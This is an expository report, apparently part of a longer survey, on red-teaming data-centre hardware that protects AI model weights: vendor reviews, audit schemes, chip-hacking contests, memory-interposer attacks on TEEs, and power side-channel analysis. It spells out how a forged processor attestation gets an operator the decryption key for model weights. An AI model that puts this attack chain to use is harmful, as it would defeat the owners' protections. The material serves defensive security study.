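Language models now do part of the work at each stage of pre-manufacture testing. Hasan and colleagues describe tools that list what a design must protect, match its parts to known classes of weakness, draft test plans and write the properties that formal verification tries to prove. They tried out the whole sequence by running an automated workflow on one module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The module passes configuration requests to the accelerator's other units.

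The workflow found that the module never checks whether a sender is authorized to make a request. It drafted five directed tests and ran them in simulation. Of the 31 requests it sent, 30 reached other units and counted as violations, and the remaining one went to an unused address.

These 30 violations amount to one finding because they all result from the same missing check. The omission may not be a flaw, since the designer of a complete chip can put the check in front of the module. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the module. The study shows that an agent can produce a working test from design code, but not that it would find something a competent engineer would miss, because the missing check is fairly plain from the module's code.

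Google tried a harder case, although on firmware already in use. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, used Google's Gemini models to search Intel's code for leaks through speculative execution, in which a processor executes instructions before it is clear whether they are needed and leaves traces even when the results are discarded. The search covered 97 functions in about five hours and produced some 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates, and many others described leaks that an attacker could not use. After about three days of sorting, the reviewers had 16 distinct candidates. Intel had already fixed nine, five were new, and two would work only on a processor with different behaviour.

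About one report in forty led to the discovery of a new security flaw, which is a very good yield for three days of sorting. The team could also use the nine old flaws in place of planted ones to estimate what share of flaws Gemini finds, if it also counted the fixed flaws that Gemini missed.

Gemini did less well on memory corruption. Its reports looked plausible, and their errors were often ones that a human reviewer might make, so checking them became the bottleneck. Swidowski and colleagues also found that it misjudged cases that depended on processor behavior. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and some of its limits, such as how much code it could read at once, may not apply to newer models. But a better model would still need either accurate documentation of the hardware or a machine to test its guesses on.

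Two contests asked teams to attack chip designs with AI. IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026), held with a hardware security conference, asked red teams to use language models to hide Trojans (malicious changes to a circuit) in small benchmark designs. Blue teams used models and analysis tools to find them. Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) had only attackers, whose agents had to find security flaws, insert Trojans and defeat techniques that disguise a circuit's function, with as little human help as possible. The organisers planned to grade entries on success rate, autonomy, performance across several designs and the quality of a live dashboard.

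These announcements show what researchers think agents might soon do. Succeeding on a small benchmark circuit would be much easier than succeeding on a data-centre accelerator, whose design files are far larger and normally unavailable to outsiders.

### When a large customer reviews the design

Cloud companies buy processors in bulk and rent them out for confidential computing, so they have a strong reason to look for flaws before customers or attackers find them. They also buy enough that a chipmaker will show them its source code. Google has used this position to run three reviews with published results.

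The first concerned the AMD Secure Processor, the root of trust in AMD's server processors. Forshaw (2022) reports that AMD gave the team source code, as well as production samples for trying hardware attacks. The review found 19 issues, including misused cryptography and memory corruption, and AMD fixed them. An AMD security bulletin (2022) credits reviews with Google and two other customers, Microsoft and Oracle.

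Google and Intel reviewed the first version of TDX before its release. They confirmed ten vulnerabilities in the code, according to Google Project Zero's *Technical Report into Intel TDX* (2023). The audit lasted nine months, according to Paganini's *Google researchers found multiple security issues in Intel TDX* (2023). The reviewers had no machine that could run TDX, so they could not test attacks on real hardware.

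The next version, TDX 1.5, can move a running protected workload from one server to another. This and other changes added almost 35,000 lines of code. Microsoft reviewed the new version with Intel for several months before release, ending with a joint hackathon, and they found weaknesses that needed fixing. Google then spent five months of 2025 on the released version, this time with a suitable machine and a toolkit it wrote for live experiments. It found five more vulnerabilities and flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

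One of the five flaws would have let a malicious server operator fully compromise a workload protected by the TEE, using only software. Intel's internal testing and Microsoft's review had both missed it. Intel patched all five before Google published, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

Google's review of TDX is probably the clearest public evidence of what another capable outside team can add. It also shows how much such a review depends on the maker's cooperation. Google did not review the code that checks the processor's configuration before TDX starts, because it didn't have access to that code. Swidowski and colleagues describe this step as undocumented, closed source and complex, which would normally be a reason to examine it. They also excluded attacks that reveal which parts of memory a workload uses. Academic researchers, who choose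 their own targets, had already published other side-channel attacks on TDX.

The two Intel reviews mainly covered firmware and attackers who control the host's software. They included little about an operator with an interposer and access to the board.

Google also has a stake in the results, since it sells machines that use TDX and wants customers to trust them. Intel has a large say in what counts as a vulnerability. For example, it assigned no vulnerability number to a bug that lets the host shut TDX down, reasoning that a host can switch the machine off anyway. That seems reasonable, but a reader who counts only the five vulnerabilities is using Intel's definition. Google published the full technical details, so readers can judge the classification for themselves.

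### Approved reviewers and no pass mark

Few customers have Google's buying power. Before 2023, many data-centre operators hired outside experts to audit the firmware of the devices they bought. Writing on behalf of Microsoft, Bryankel (2023) explains in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that only the operator that commissioned an audit gained assurance from it. Manufacturers had to meet overlapping demands from several operators, and smaller customers learned nothing from the audits.

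The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023 to replace these repeated audits with shared ones. Microsoft and Google were among the initiators. The project approves security firms as reviewers. A device maker hires one of them, gives it the design material and receives a confidential report. If the maker wants an official endorsement, it must publish a short version of the report.

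Kondziela and colleagues describe a review as having up to three scopes, each building on the one before. In Scope 1, reviewers look for vulnerabilities that could compromise a single component, mostly by reading its firmware. In Scope 2, they examine how components interact. In one device, they found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new TEE, so an attacker could use one to exploit the other. Scope 3 covers physical attacks and may include laboratory work with fault injection and side channels.

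For a company that rents a server, the scope of the review matters more than the endorsement, because a thorough Scope 1 review could still leave open whether an operator with the board on a workbench can get the attestation key.

S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. The reviewer confirms that a competent review took place and lists the findings, and each buyer decides whether they are acceptable. A maker can publish a report with unresolved problems, and Kondziela and colleagues recommend doing so because the maker then controls how the problems are disclosed. A pass mark would tempt makers to shop for a lenient reviewer and reviewers to stop looking once a device met the threshold. Without one, a busy buyer may mistake the endorsement for a pass. The Open Compute Project makes this mistake more likely by calling a listed device an "approved product" and issuing logos for use with it.

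The maker also controls publication. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* says that only prospective clients themselves can submit the report, and that they may delay it until fixes are ready or withhold it. This makes it easier for a maker to agree to a thorough review. It also means that the published reports are more favourable than the reviews as a whole, and that a device without a report may not have been reviewed or may have done badly.

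At the launch, Bryankel reported that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a public short-form audit, for its Instinct MI300X accelerators. The early reviews also covered Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips started by Microsoft, AMD and others. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the firm's assessment of version 0.9, which Microsoft hired it to carry out in August and September 2023.

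Microsoft asked the reviewers to check that nobody could bypass firmware authentication, that signing did not leak the device's secrets through side channels, and that the countermeasures against fault injection were sound. They found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers fixed before the report came out. Part of Caliptra is read-only code that a chip's owner can never update, so reviewing version 0.9 was much better than reviewing a finished product. NCC Group had also helped to design S.A.F.E., so it knew the method well and had some interest in its success.

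S.A.F.E. did not give manufacturers security requirements to design for. The Open Compute Project added these in January 2026 with version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), which sets requirements for each type of device. According to Semiconductor Engineering, accelerators must meet a baseline common to all devices and further requirements for memory and the root of trust. Memory must support hardware encryption, firmware must resist being rolled back to older versions, and the root of trust must include protections against fault injection and side channels. A S.A.F.E. reviewer can now check a device against these requirements as well as look for flaws. If the device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure.

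The two programmes together come closer to a pass mark, but S.O.L.I.D. is meant to guide designers and does not set "definite specifications". A requirement for "protections against fault injection", for example, does not specify how strong they must be. The RP2350 had such protections, and determined testers still got past them. To know how strong a protection is, a buyer needs physical test results under Scope 3, preferably with an attack-potential score.

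### A public prize for breaking a chip

When Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 chip in August 2024, it publicly offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody succeeded. The company then doubled the prize to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It received four valid entries and paid $20,000 for each, although it had promised only one prize.

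All four attacks needed physical access to the chip, though they worked in different ways.

| Entrant | Principle of the attack | Defence available when the results came out |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Disturbed the power to the permanent memory during start-up, so that the chip misread its own security settings | None for existing chips |
| Marius Muench | Used a voltage fault to make the start-up code accept a command it should have refused | Switch off a function that many products do not need |
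| Kévin Courdesses | Used a laser to make the signature check examine the wrong data | None for existing chips |
| IOActive | Imaged the memory cells with an ion beam, which revealed pairs of bits though not yet single ones | Store secrets in a pattern that looks the same under the beam |

Outside the contest, Hextree, working on commission, found another attack, which uses electromagnetic faults, and Raspberry Pi could offer settings to block it. Early testing is valuable for finding attacks like Cullen's and Courdesses's. Raspberry Pi expected to remove the weaknesses behind both in a later revision of the silicon, which doesn't protect chips already in products. The contest did at least expose them within months of the launch, when fewer products depended on the chip.

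IOActive's result may also matter well beyond Raspberry Pi, because the chip's permanent memory is an off-the-shelf design, a type engineers widely regard as highly secure. IOActive had not tried the technique on other versions but believed it would apply broadly. As with NVIDIA's management controller, the flaw was in a part the manufacturer had bought from another company.

Raspberry Pi concluded that its voltage detectors were less effective than it had thought, that inducing several faults in a row was easier, and that laser attacks were cheaper and simpler. An attacker's costs are the hardest thing for a design team to estimate, and the contest measured some of them directly. *Security through Transparency*, a joint academic paper by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, later described the attacks so that other chipmakers could learn from them too.

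A contest without a winner can also mislead. If Raspberry Pi had closed this one after the first month, it could have advertised a chip that no hacker had beaten. Muench described his own entry as a multi-month project with many dead ends, so a month was too short. A later contest invited side-channel attacks on the company's hardened encryption software. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) reported no winner after about three months and extended the deadline to 31 December 2025. Because the first contest also went a month without a winner before the chip was beaten, this result is only modest evidence that the encryption software is strong.

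The prize money alone can't explain why people took part. An expert who worked for four months with a one-in-four chance of winning $20,000 would make $5,000 on average, or $1,250 a month, which is far less than they could earn as a consultant. Contestants must also be working for reputation, publications or fun. These motives favour attacks that make a good conference talk and do little to encourage patient checking of a dull component.

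### Who should pay for an attack on an accelerator?

The RP2350 is cheap enough that testers can destroy dozens of them. An accelerator board is far too expensive for that, needs a server to run in, and has far less public documentation. An open contest to break one would therefore exclude most of the people who might win, unless the sponsor supplied the hardware.

Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals, now closed, suggested three models for red-teaming: paying dedicated teams, running closed competitions that give vetted experts substantial time and resources, and running competitions open to anyone. Longview was willing to fund any of these, but its ideal applicant was perhaps an experienced team that would carry out its own attacks and also run several competitions over time. The call offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for five kinds of work, one of which was red-teaming.

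It proposed that the testers start with the parts that many protections share, such as secure boot and the memory that stores keys, in leading chips like NVIDIA's H100. For devices that limit how fast data can leave a server, it suggested "builder-breaker" competitions, in which some teams build the limiter and others try to defeat it.

The table below compares these models with the existing arrangements. The judgements about incentives are inferred from who pays and who benefits, because nobody has measured how hard each kind of team tries.

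| Arrangement | Independence from the maker | Access | Cost | Incentive to find faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own team | None | Full design from the start, except for bought-in parts | Salaries and a laboratory | Strong while fixes are cheap, weaker near a launch |
| Joint review with a large customer | Partial, as the customer often sells the product on | Source code and sometimes hardware, as far as the maker agrees | Months of expert time on both sides | Strong, as the customer suffers if the product fails |
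| S.A.F.E. review | Partial, as the maker usually hires the reviewer and controls publication | Design documents, source code and engineers | A fee, and the maker's time | The reviewer's reputation, set against its wish for repeat business |
| Open competition | High for entrants, though the sponsor sets the rules | Usually public documents and hardware the entrants buy | Low for the sponsor, as entrants bear the cost of failure | Strong for striking attacks, weak for long and uncertain work |
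| Vetted competition | High if an outside funder runs it | Whatever the organiser can supply | High, as teams need hardware and time whether they win or not | Prize money and rivalry |
| Dedicated team with outside funding | High | Limited unless the maker cooperates | High and continuous | Steady, if the funder also values negative results |

The testers who know the design best tend to work for the maker or need its goodwill, while fully independent testers usually lack the design documents. An outside funder could ease this problem by paying a team to do the testing, provided the maker agrees to supply the documents and not to block publication once it has had time to fix the flaws. S.A.F.E. gives makers more control than this arrangement would, which may be one reason they take part.

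For accelerators, a vetted competition looks more promising than an open one. The organiser could buy a few boards, share them among teams chosen for their different skills, and pay for several months' work whatever the outcome. It could also record how long each team spent and which attacks it tried. Longview Philanthropy wants tests that can credibly show, even to non-technical observers, that there are no vulnerabilities. An unclaimed prize can't show that if nobody knows how many good laboratories tried for it.

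## What can testers do with access to memory and circuit boards?

A tester with a server on a workbench can learn a great deal without opening any chip, because the connections between chips carry firmware, keys and working data. Many of these connections run through sockets or exposed contacts that a technician or the operator of a rented server can reach.

The weights pass through several of these connections on their way to the accelerator. Once attestation has succeeded, the server's main processor holds them as ciphertext in memory modules, the removable cards that plug into the circuit board. It then re-encrypts them under different keys and sends them over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and devices such as accelerators. The accelerator must decrypt them to compute with them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*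 (2026) on NVIDIA's H100, whose working memory sits in the same package as the chip. A tester would have to open the package to reach that memory, but can remove a memory module by hand.

### Debug ports and firmware storage

Testers look for debug ports early because an open one can make other attacks unnecessary. Engineers use these ports to halt a processor, read its memory and step through its code. The maker needs them during development and repair, but should lock them before selling the board. A tester checks whether the lock works on a board as sold, whether it is already active during startup, and whether the same secret unlocks every board of that type.

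The lock is often a setting in the chip's permanent memory, so it works only if the chip reads the setting correctly. Aedan Cullen's winning entry in the Raspberry Pi contest made the chip misread this kind of setting. If a port is open for a legitimate reason, such as a repair, attestation should reveal that so the customer can withhold the weights.

Much of a server's firmware sits in separate memory chips on the board so that the maker can update it, and anyone who holds the board can read those chips or replace their contents. Testers can read the firmware to look for flaws, and occasionally find a password or key that a developer left there. They can also write to the chips to test secure boot, including whether the machine refuses an old firmware version that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

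A careful tester also asks whether anyone could swap the firmware after it is checked but before it runs. The safe design copies the firmware first and then checks the copy. Gu and colleagues traced the H100's startup and found that it does this. The driver puts the firmware in unprotected memory, and the accelerator's security processor copies it before verifying the signature. On boards with an additional root-of-trust chip, two separate checks cover the security processor's own firmware, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

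Gu and colleagues also report that a small memory chip attached to the accelerator can hold the setting that turns on confidential computing. Someone who has the board might well be able to change the setting. Customers can protect themselves by checking the accelerator's attestation every time instead of assuming the setting is unchanged.

### How encrypted memory can leak

Memory modules hold only ciphertext from the TEE, so listening to their traffic ought to be useless. It isn't, because current server processors use deterministic encryption. The ciphertext *C* depends on the key *K*, the address *A* and the stored value *M*, and on nothing else:

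*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *M*).

If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address and updates it three times. The ciphertexts below are invented.

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | K4 | K4 |
| Second | no | T9 | B2 |
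| Third | yes | K4 | R7 |

In the deterministic column, an observer without the key can tell that the first and third answers agree. If he can also get the program to store an answer he already knows, he learns that K4 means "yes", and from then on he can read every answer at that address. He learns nothing from comparing the entries in the last column.

The trick works only when a block of data has few possible values. The encryption method encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. If a block can contain only 16 different values, the observer needs a dictionary of 16 entries, but a block of random data has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a dictionary. A block of model weights might contain eight two-byte numbers, and the same eight would seldom appear together again, so an observer would probably struggle to read weights this way.

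Signing a message is much more exposed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that common signing software uses successive pieces of the secret key to pick entries from a short table. An observer who recognises each entry by its ciphertext recovers the key piece by piece. If it is an attestation key, it is enough to obtain the weights.

Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did vary the ciphertext with each write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave this up to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. To vary the ciphertext, the processor has to keep a counter for each block of memory. If every 64 bytes of data needed an 8-byte counter, a terabyte would need about 125 gigabytes more for the counters. The processor would also have to protect the counters and fetch them on every access, which would slow the system down.

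### From a $170,000 attack to a $50 one

Researchers had monitored memory traffic before. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used memory addresses, which processors send unencrypted, to infer what a protected program was doing. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of the equipment for such earlier work at about $170,000, which made it easy for TEE users to see the threat as impractical outside a laboratory.

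A cheaper line of attack began with *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), which makes a memory module misreport itself to the processor. For about $10 and with one-time access to the module, an attacker can create aliases, meaning two addresses that lead to the same physical memory. The processor guards the protected address, but the attacker reaches its contents through the alias. This broke the attestation of SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines. AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases at start-up, as Intel's server TEEs also do.

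Three attacks with interposers followed in 2025. Two targeted Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. SGX protects a single program or part of one. The third attack, TEE.fail, targeted DDR5, the memory generation in current servers.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik |
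| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server and control over when the protected program runs | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD-protected workload |

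WireTap's interposer reads memory traffic without changing it. According to Intel, the researchers built a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext for data with few possible values, similar to the one in the toy example. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they used it to extract SGX's attestation key, with equipment they could build from second-hand electronics.

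Battering RAM's interposer interferes with memory traffic. The speakers in TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) explained that it gets past the firmware fixes that followed BadRAM because it behaves normally while the machine checks for aliases at start-up, then creates them later. A start-up check can't rule out later changes in the interposer's behaviour. KU Leuven put the module's cost at under €50.

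TEE.fail returned to eavesdropping on memory traffic, this time on hardware that many people had expected to be too fast for cheap equipment to monitor. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one memory channel, while Intel's TEEs require a server with at least 16, so they needed control of the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. Such control would be a demanding requirement in most security tests, but the operator of a rented server already has it.

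The machine the researchers attacked had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so its firmware contained every available fix. They extracted its provisioning key, which certifies the machine's attestation keys. With that key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any statement about SGX or TDX. AMD's newest server processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the software running the host, but not from someone reading the signals on the wires. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these processors.

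The drop in cost takes four points off an attack's score on either scale, because ENISA's price guide classes $170,000 equipment as specialised and $1,000 equipment as standard. The time needed also adds less to the score. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts WireTap at under 45 minutes and TEE.fail at about 15. These figures presumably leave out the months of research and the building of the interposer, so they apply to repeating an attack and are a poor guide to the time needed for the first success.

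Chuang and colleagues also showed that protecting the attestation key would not have been enough. Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep transactions private, gives all its validating machines the same master key. The researchers took a private key directly from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. An AI company that sends one decryption key for its weights to every server it rents would take the same risk, because an attacker could get the key from the least well guarded server.

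### How a stolen processor key defeats the accelerator's attestation

A flaw in Intel's memory encryption can also undermine the security of the accelerator in the rented server, even though the accelerator has its own NVIDIA-certified identity and attestation key. This is because an H100 cannot run a protected workload alone. It works with a confidential virtual machine, an operating system running inside the main processor's TEE, and the customer relies on this virtual machine to handle the accelerator properly.

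When everything works, the trust builds up as follows.

1. The processor signs a statement that a genuine confidential virtual machine is running the approved software.
2. That software asks the accelerator for its own signed statement, checks it against NVIDIA's certificates, and sets up encrypted communication.
3. The customer accepts the result because the first statement shows that trustworthy software did the checking, and releases the key to the weights.

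An operator who has extracted the provisioning key from any one suitable Intel server can satisfy the customer without providing any of this protection.

1. He runs an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory he can read, and signs a false statement that it is a confidential one.
2. He obtains a genuine statement from a genuine NVIDIA accelerator, which may be in a different computer.
3. He presents both. The signatures are valid and the reported software is the approved version, so the customer releases the key.
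4. The ordinary virtual machine decrypts the weights, and the operator copies them.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this against two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel's TEE. One was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

TEE.fail did not extract any key from the accelerator, forge NVIDIA's signature, read the memory inside the accelerator's package, or decrypt the traffic of a properly protected session. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's identity key is burned into the chip during manufacture and only one internal security engine can use it. A customer whose processor is still trustworthy therefore loses no protection on the accelerator's side. But the customer checks whether the processor is trustworthy by relying on a signature that an attacker can now produce.

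### Who should worry about an interposer?

Intel and AMD both say these attacks fall outside the protection they promise for their TEEs. Intel states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. It assigned no vulnerability number to the first two attacks. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), when the researchers extended their work to DDR5. For the same reason, AMD announced no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

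NVIDIA's confidential computing has a different threat model. Gu and colleagues include attackers who listen to or alter PCIe traffic, and even those who unplug the accelerator, but exclude those who open the package to probe the chip or its memory. NVIDIA's design therefore has to withstand an interposer on the accelerator's PCIe connection. But the accelerator needs a processor TEE to work with, so in practice the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude, such as an interposer on the processor's memory, can also affect NVIDIA's customers.

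The vendors have a reasonable case. Intel published the limits in 2021, well before the attacks. Stronger encryption would use more memory and reduce speed for every customer, including the many whose servers are in guarded buildings. Intel has also told the researchers that no processor update can change the encryption, so calling it a vulnerability would create a permanent warning with no fix. The Ritual employee, though critical of the industry, grants that armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at a large cloud company are a real obstacle. An attacker there would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running machine and get the results out, with a fair chance that a colleague would notice.

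Customers object that they cannot see any of this. The essay points out that Google publishes the firmware binaries for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could run one on a suitable server in a basement. The attestation would look the same as one from Google's data centre, because attestations from Google's ordinary confidential machines did not identify the building or its owner. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) more broadly criticises companies that sell TEE-based services for exaggerating their promises. A vendor's technical paper may be frank about physical attacks while the company that resells the feature advertises protection from "the operator", who most readers would assume has physical access to the servers.

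Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the essay, takes a different view. She calls it a mistake to think confidential computing removes the host from the circle of trust. In her view, it makes handing over customers' data technically impractical, and a cloud company would not order its staff to steal because a single whistleblower could ruin it. As with any covert adversary, the argument is weaker for an unknown firm offering cheap accelerators, which has less to lose. The essay adds that a government can compel a cloud company to cooperate in secret, which would remove the need to sneak an interposer into the data center.

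The vendors' exclusion seems fair as a description of the product, but it doesn't answer the renter's original question of whether the people who look after the server can read the weights. For that, the renter needs evidence about the building and its operator as well as the chip.

### Which defences would work?

Encryption that varies with every write would defeat the dictionaries behind WireTap and TEE.fail, but it needs new silicon, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. De Meulemeester and colleagues name memory built into the processor's package as the other principled solution, though its size is fixed and limited. Accelerators such as the H100 already use such memory for speed.

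Neither the old scheme nor a randomised one hides the addresses. If a program looked up each word of a customer's prompt in a table, the addresses would reveal the words even if nobody could decrypt the entries. To prevent this, the program has to access memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the prompt, which is slow and difficult for large programs.

Integrity protection is meant to detect changes an attacker makes to memory. The processor stores a short authentication code with each block, computed with a secret key, and rejects a block whose code does not match. This stops forged data but not replay, where an attacker saves a block with its valid code and later restores both over newer data. To detect replay, the processor must also track which version of each block is the latest, which again requires storing counters.

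Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against aliases like Battering RAM's. The mode would not stop an attacker who only listens to memory traffic, so it addresses only one of the three attacks. *SecDDR* (2022) proposed protecting the connection itself by having the processor and each memory module agree on a new key at every start, or whenever a module is replaced, and use it to authenticate what passes between them. This would require extra logic in the memory modules and a trusted party to certify them, and an observer could still see the type of each command and the flow of traffic.

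Binding the accelerator to its host would make it harder to pass off an accelerator in another computer as one's own, but binding alone would do little to stop the operator of a rented server. The processor's attestation would name the accelerator, and the accelerator's attestation would include a value from the virtual machine using it. An attacker who can forge the processor's attestation can put anything in it, so the operator could name an accelerator he owns and connect it to his unprotected virtual machine.

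A list of acceptable processors does limit a forger. Each processor has a unique identifier that the chipmaker's certificates tie to its keys. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a machine signs this identifier, and the customer checks the signature along with the usual attestation. A key stolen from a server in a basement is tied to that server's identifier, which is not on the list. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests with Intel's TEEs. If a listed machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can withdraw its signature without waiting for the chipmaker.

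AMD and Intel have similar schemes. AMD can issue a cloud company a key that marks statements as coming from that company's machines, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its Intel servers. After TEE.fail, blockchain networks that had been open to any machine with a valid attestation moved towards admitting machines through lists and approvals. The Ritual employee found that every network that published a response already had such controls or added them.

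All these schemes assume that whoever has physical control of the listed machines is trustworthy. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers. The schemes protect the renter from a stranger who impersonates a trusted cloud company, but not from the company itself or one of its technicians. Against those adversaries, the renter depends on controls on the premises. According to the essay, spreading the work over several cloud companies makes it easier to catch one that falsifies results, but each company is another place from which a secret can leak.

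A red team can test part of this without an interposer. The testers present the customer's software with a valid attestation from a processor that is not on the list and see whether the software withholds the key. If the software releases the key, the customer is vulnerable to the method TEE.fail used. The fix is to change the checking software, which costs far less than a new generation of chips.

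### Encrypted racks

A frontier model needs many accelerators, and its weights and intermediate results move between them. One terabyte of weights would need at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. On the machine Gu and colleagues used, confidential computing worked with only one H100 at a time.

Newer designs extend the protection to groups of accelerators. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, maintains confidential computing across the processors, the accelerators and the fast links between them. A tester who put an interposer on such a link should find ciphertext. Another new feature, trusted I/O, lets an approved accelerator exchange data directly with a virtual machine's protected memory. Today the two have to exchange data through a shared area that the host can see, so trusted I/O should remove some of the places where information leaks.

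None of this settles the question TEE.fail raised, because the customer still needs a genuine attestation from the main processor before trusting the rest of the rack. The three attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, while the Vera Rubin rack uses NVIDIA's, so the attacks don't by themselves show whether the rack is vulnerable. A tester would first want to know whether the new processor's memory encryption is deterministic and whether its attestation keys are ever stored in external memory.

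### What outsiders could not establish about the H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to work out much of the design of NVIDIA's system from patents, a published overview, open-source drivers and their own experiments. They watched the software from inside a machine they controlled, without an interposer, and identified six kinds of data path between the virtual machine and the accelerator.

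On several paths, they found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of messages but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. For example, the host can see when certain commands pass and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. Transfer times also revealed something about the size of large transfers. None of these findings exposes the weights. The researchers reported them all to NVIDIA, and recommend encrypting the surrounding information too and making the timing less regular.

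Gu and colleagues could not assess the path that matters most to a model's owner, which carries weights, prompts and the programs that process them. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running work on its accelerators, controls this path. Because CUDA's main components are closed source, the researchers marked both confidentiality and integrity on the path as unknown. They describe how the protection ought to work, but present this as reasoned speculation.

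The accelerator's control registers are small storage locations that configure the chip and report its state. With confidential computing on, a firewall should hide most of them from the host. The researchers read about four million locations; 99.78% returned zero, while 1,042 still returned other values. Those values may be harmless readings that an administrator needs, such as a temperature, but NVIDIA has not published what these registers do. A zero is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the firewall blocked the request or that there was nothing at that location.

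It is still unclear which of the chip's security engines handles attestation, because NVIDIA attributed it to one in a talk and to another in its patents. Gu and colleagues reason that this makes no difference to security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary. It might matter considerably to someone planning a physical test, who needs to know which circuit handles the key before looking for leaks from it.

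## What can be learned from power use and electromagnetic signals?

A chip draws slightly different amounts of power for different data. A tester who measures these differences closely enough can sometimes work out a secret key, even while the chip's software runs as intended. The laboratory in the invented test recovered an attestation key this way. Researchers have used the same method to recover some of a neural network's weights, but so far only in small numbers.

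### Why a chip's power use depends on its data

Digital circuits represent bits as electrical charge, and changing a bit takes more energy than leaving it alone. If a register (a small store inside the chip) goes from 0000 to 1111, four bits change, but if it goes from 0000 to 0001, only one does. Power use therefore depends on the data being processed. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that this dependence is inherent in the hardware, so designers can't simply remove it like a bug. The changing currents also produce electromagnetic signals. A small probe close to the chip picks up signals mostly from the circuits beneath it, whereas a power measurement usually covers everything on the same supply.

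The effect of any one bit is far smaller than the noise from the rest of the chip. Suppose changing a certain bit raises the power by 1 unit, while other activity moves it up or down at random, typically by 20 units. One measurement can't reveal the difference, but random variations partly cancel when many measurements are averaged. The noise in an average of *n* measurements is 20/√*n*, so it falls to 2 units after 100 measurements and 0.2 after 10,000, at which point the 1-unit difference is easy to see.

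The tester doesn't know which bits will change, because that depends on the key. In a correlation attack, the tester therefore guesses a small piece of the key, often one byte, which has 256 possible values. For each guess, the tester predicts how many bits would change for each known input, then compares the predictions with the measured power. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) credits Brier and colleagues with first using the correlation coefficient to choose between guesses. The coefficient is 1 when the predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The numbers below are invented, and real measurements are much noisier.

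| Input | Bits that change if guess A is right | Bits that change if guess B is right | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 51.3 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 50.6 |
| Fourth | 3 | 7 | 53.4 |
| **Correlation with the measured power** | **−0.06** | **0.99** | |

Guess B is clearly better. The tester then moves on to the next byte, often using the same recordings. A 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses this way, whereas trying whole keys would take up to 2¹²⁸.

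### How many measurements does an attack need?

Testers call the recording of one operation a trace. The number of traces largely determines how long an attack takes, and the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* gives a section to estimating it. The standard estimate is

*n* = 3 + 8 × [*z* / ln((1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*))]²,

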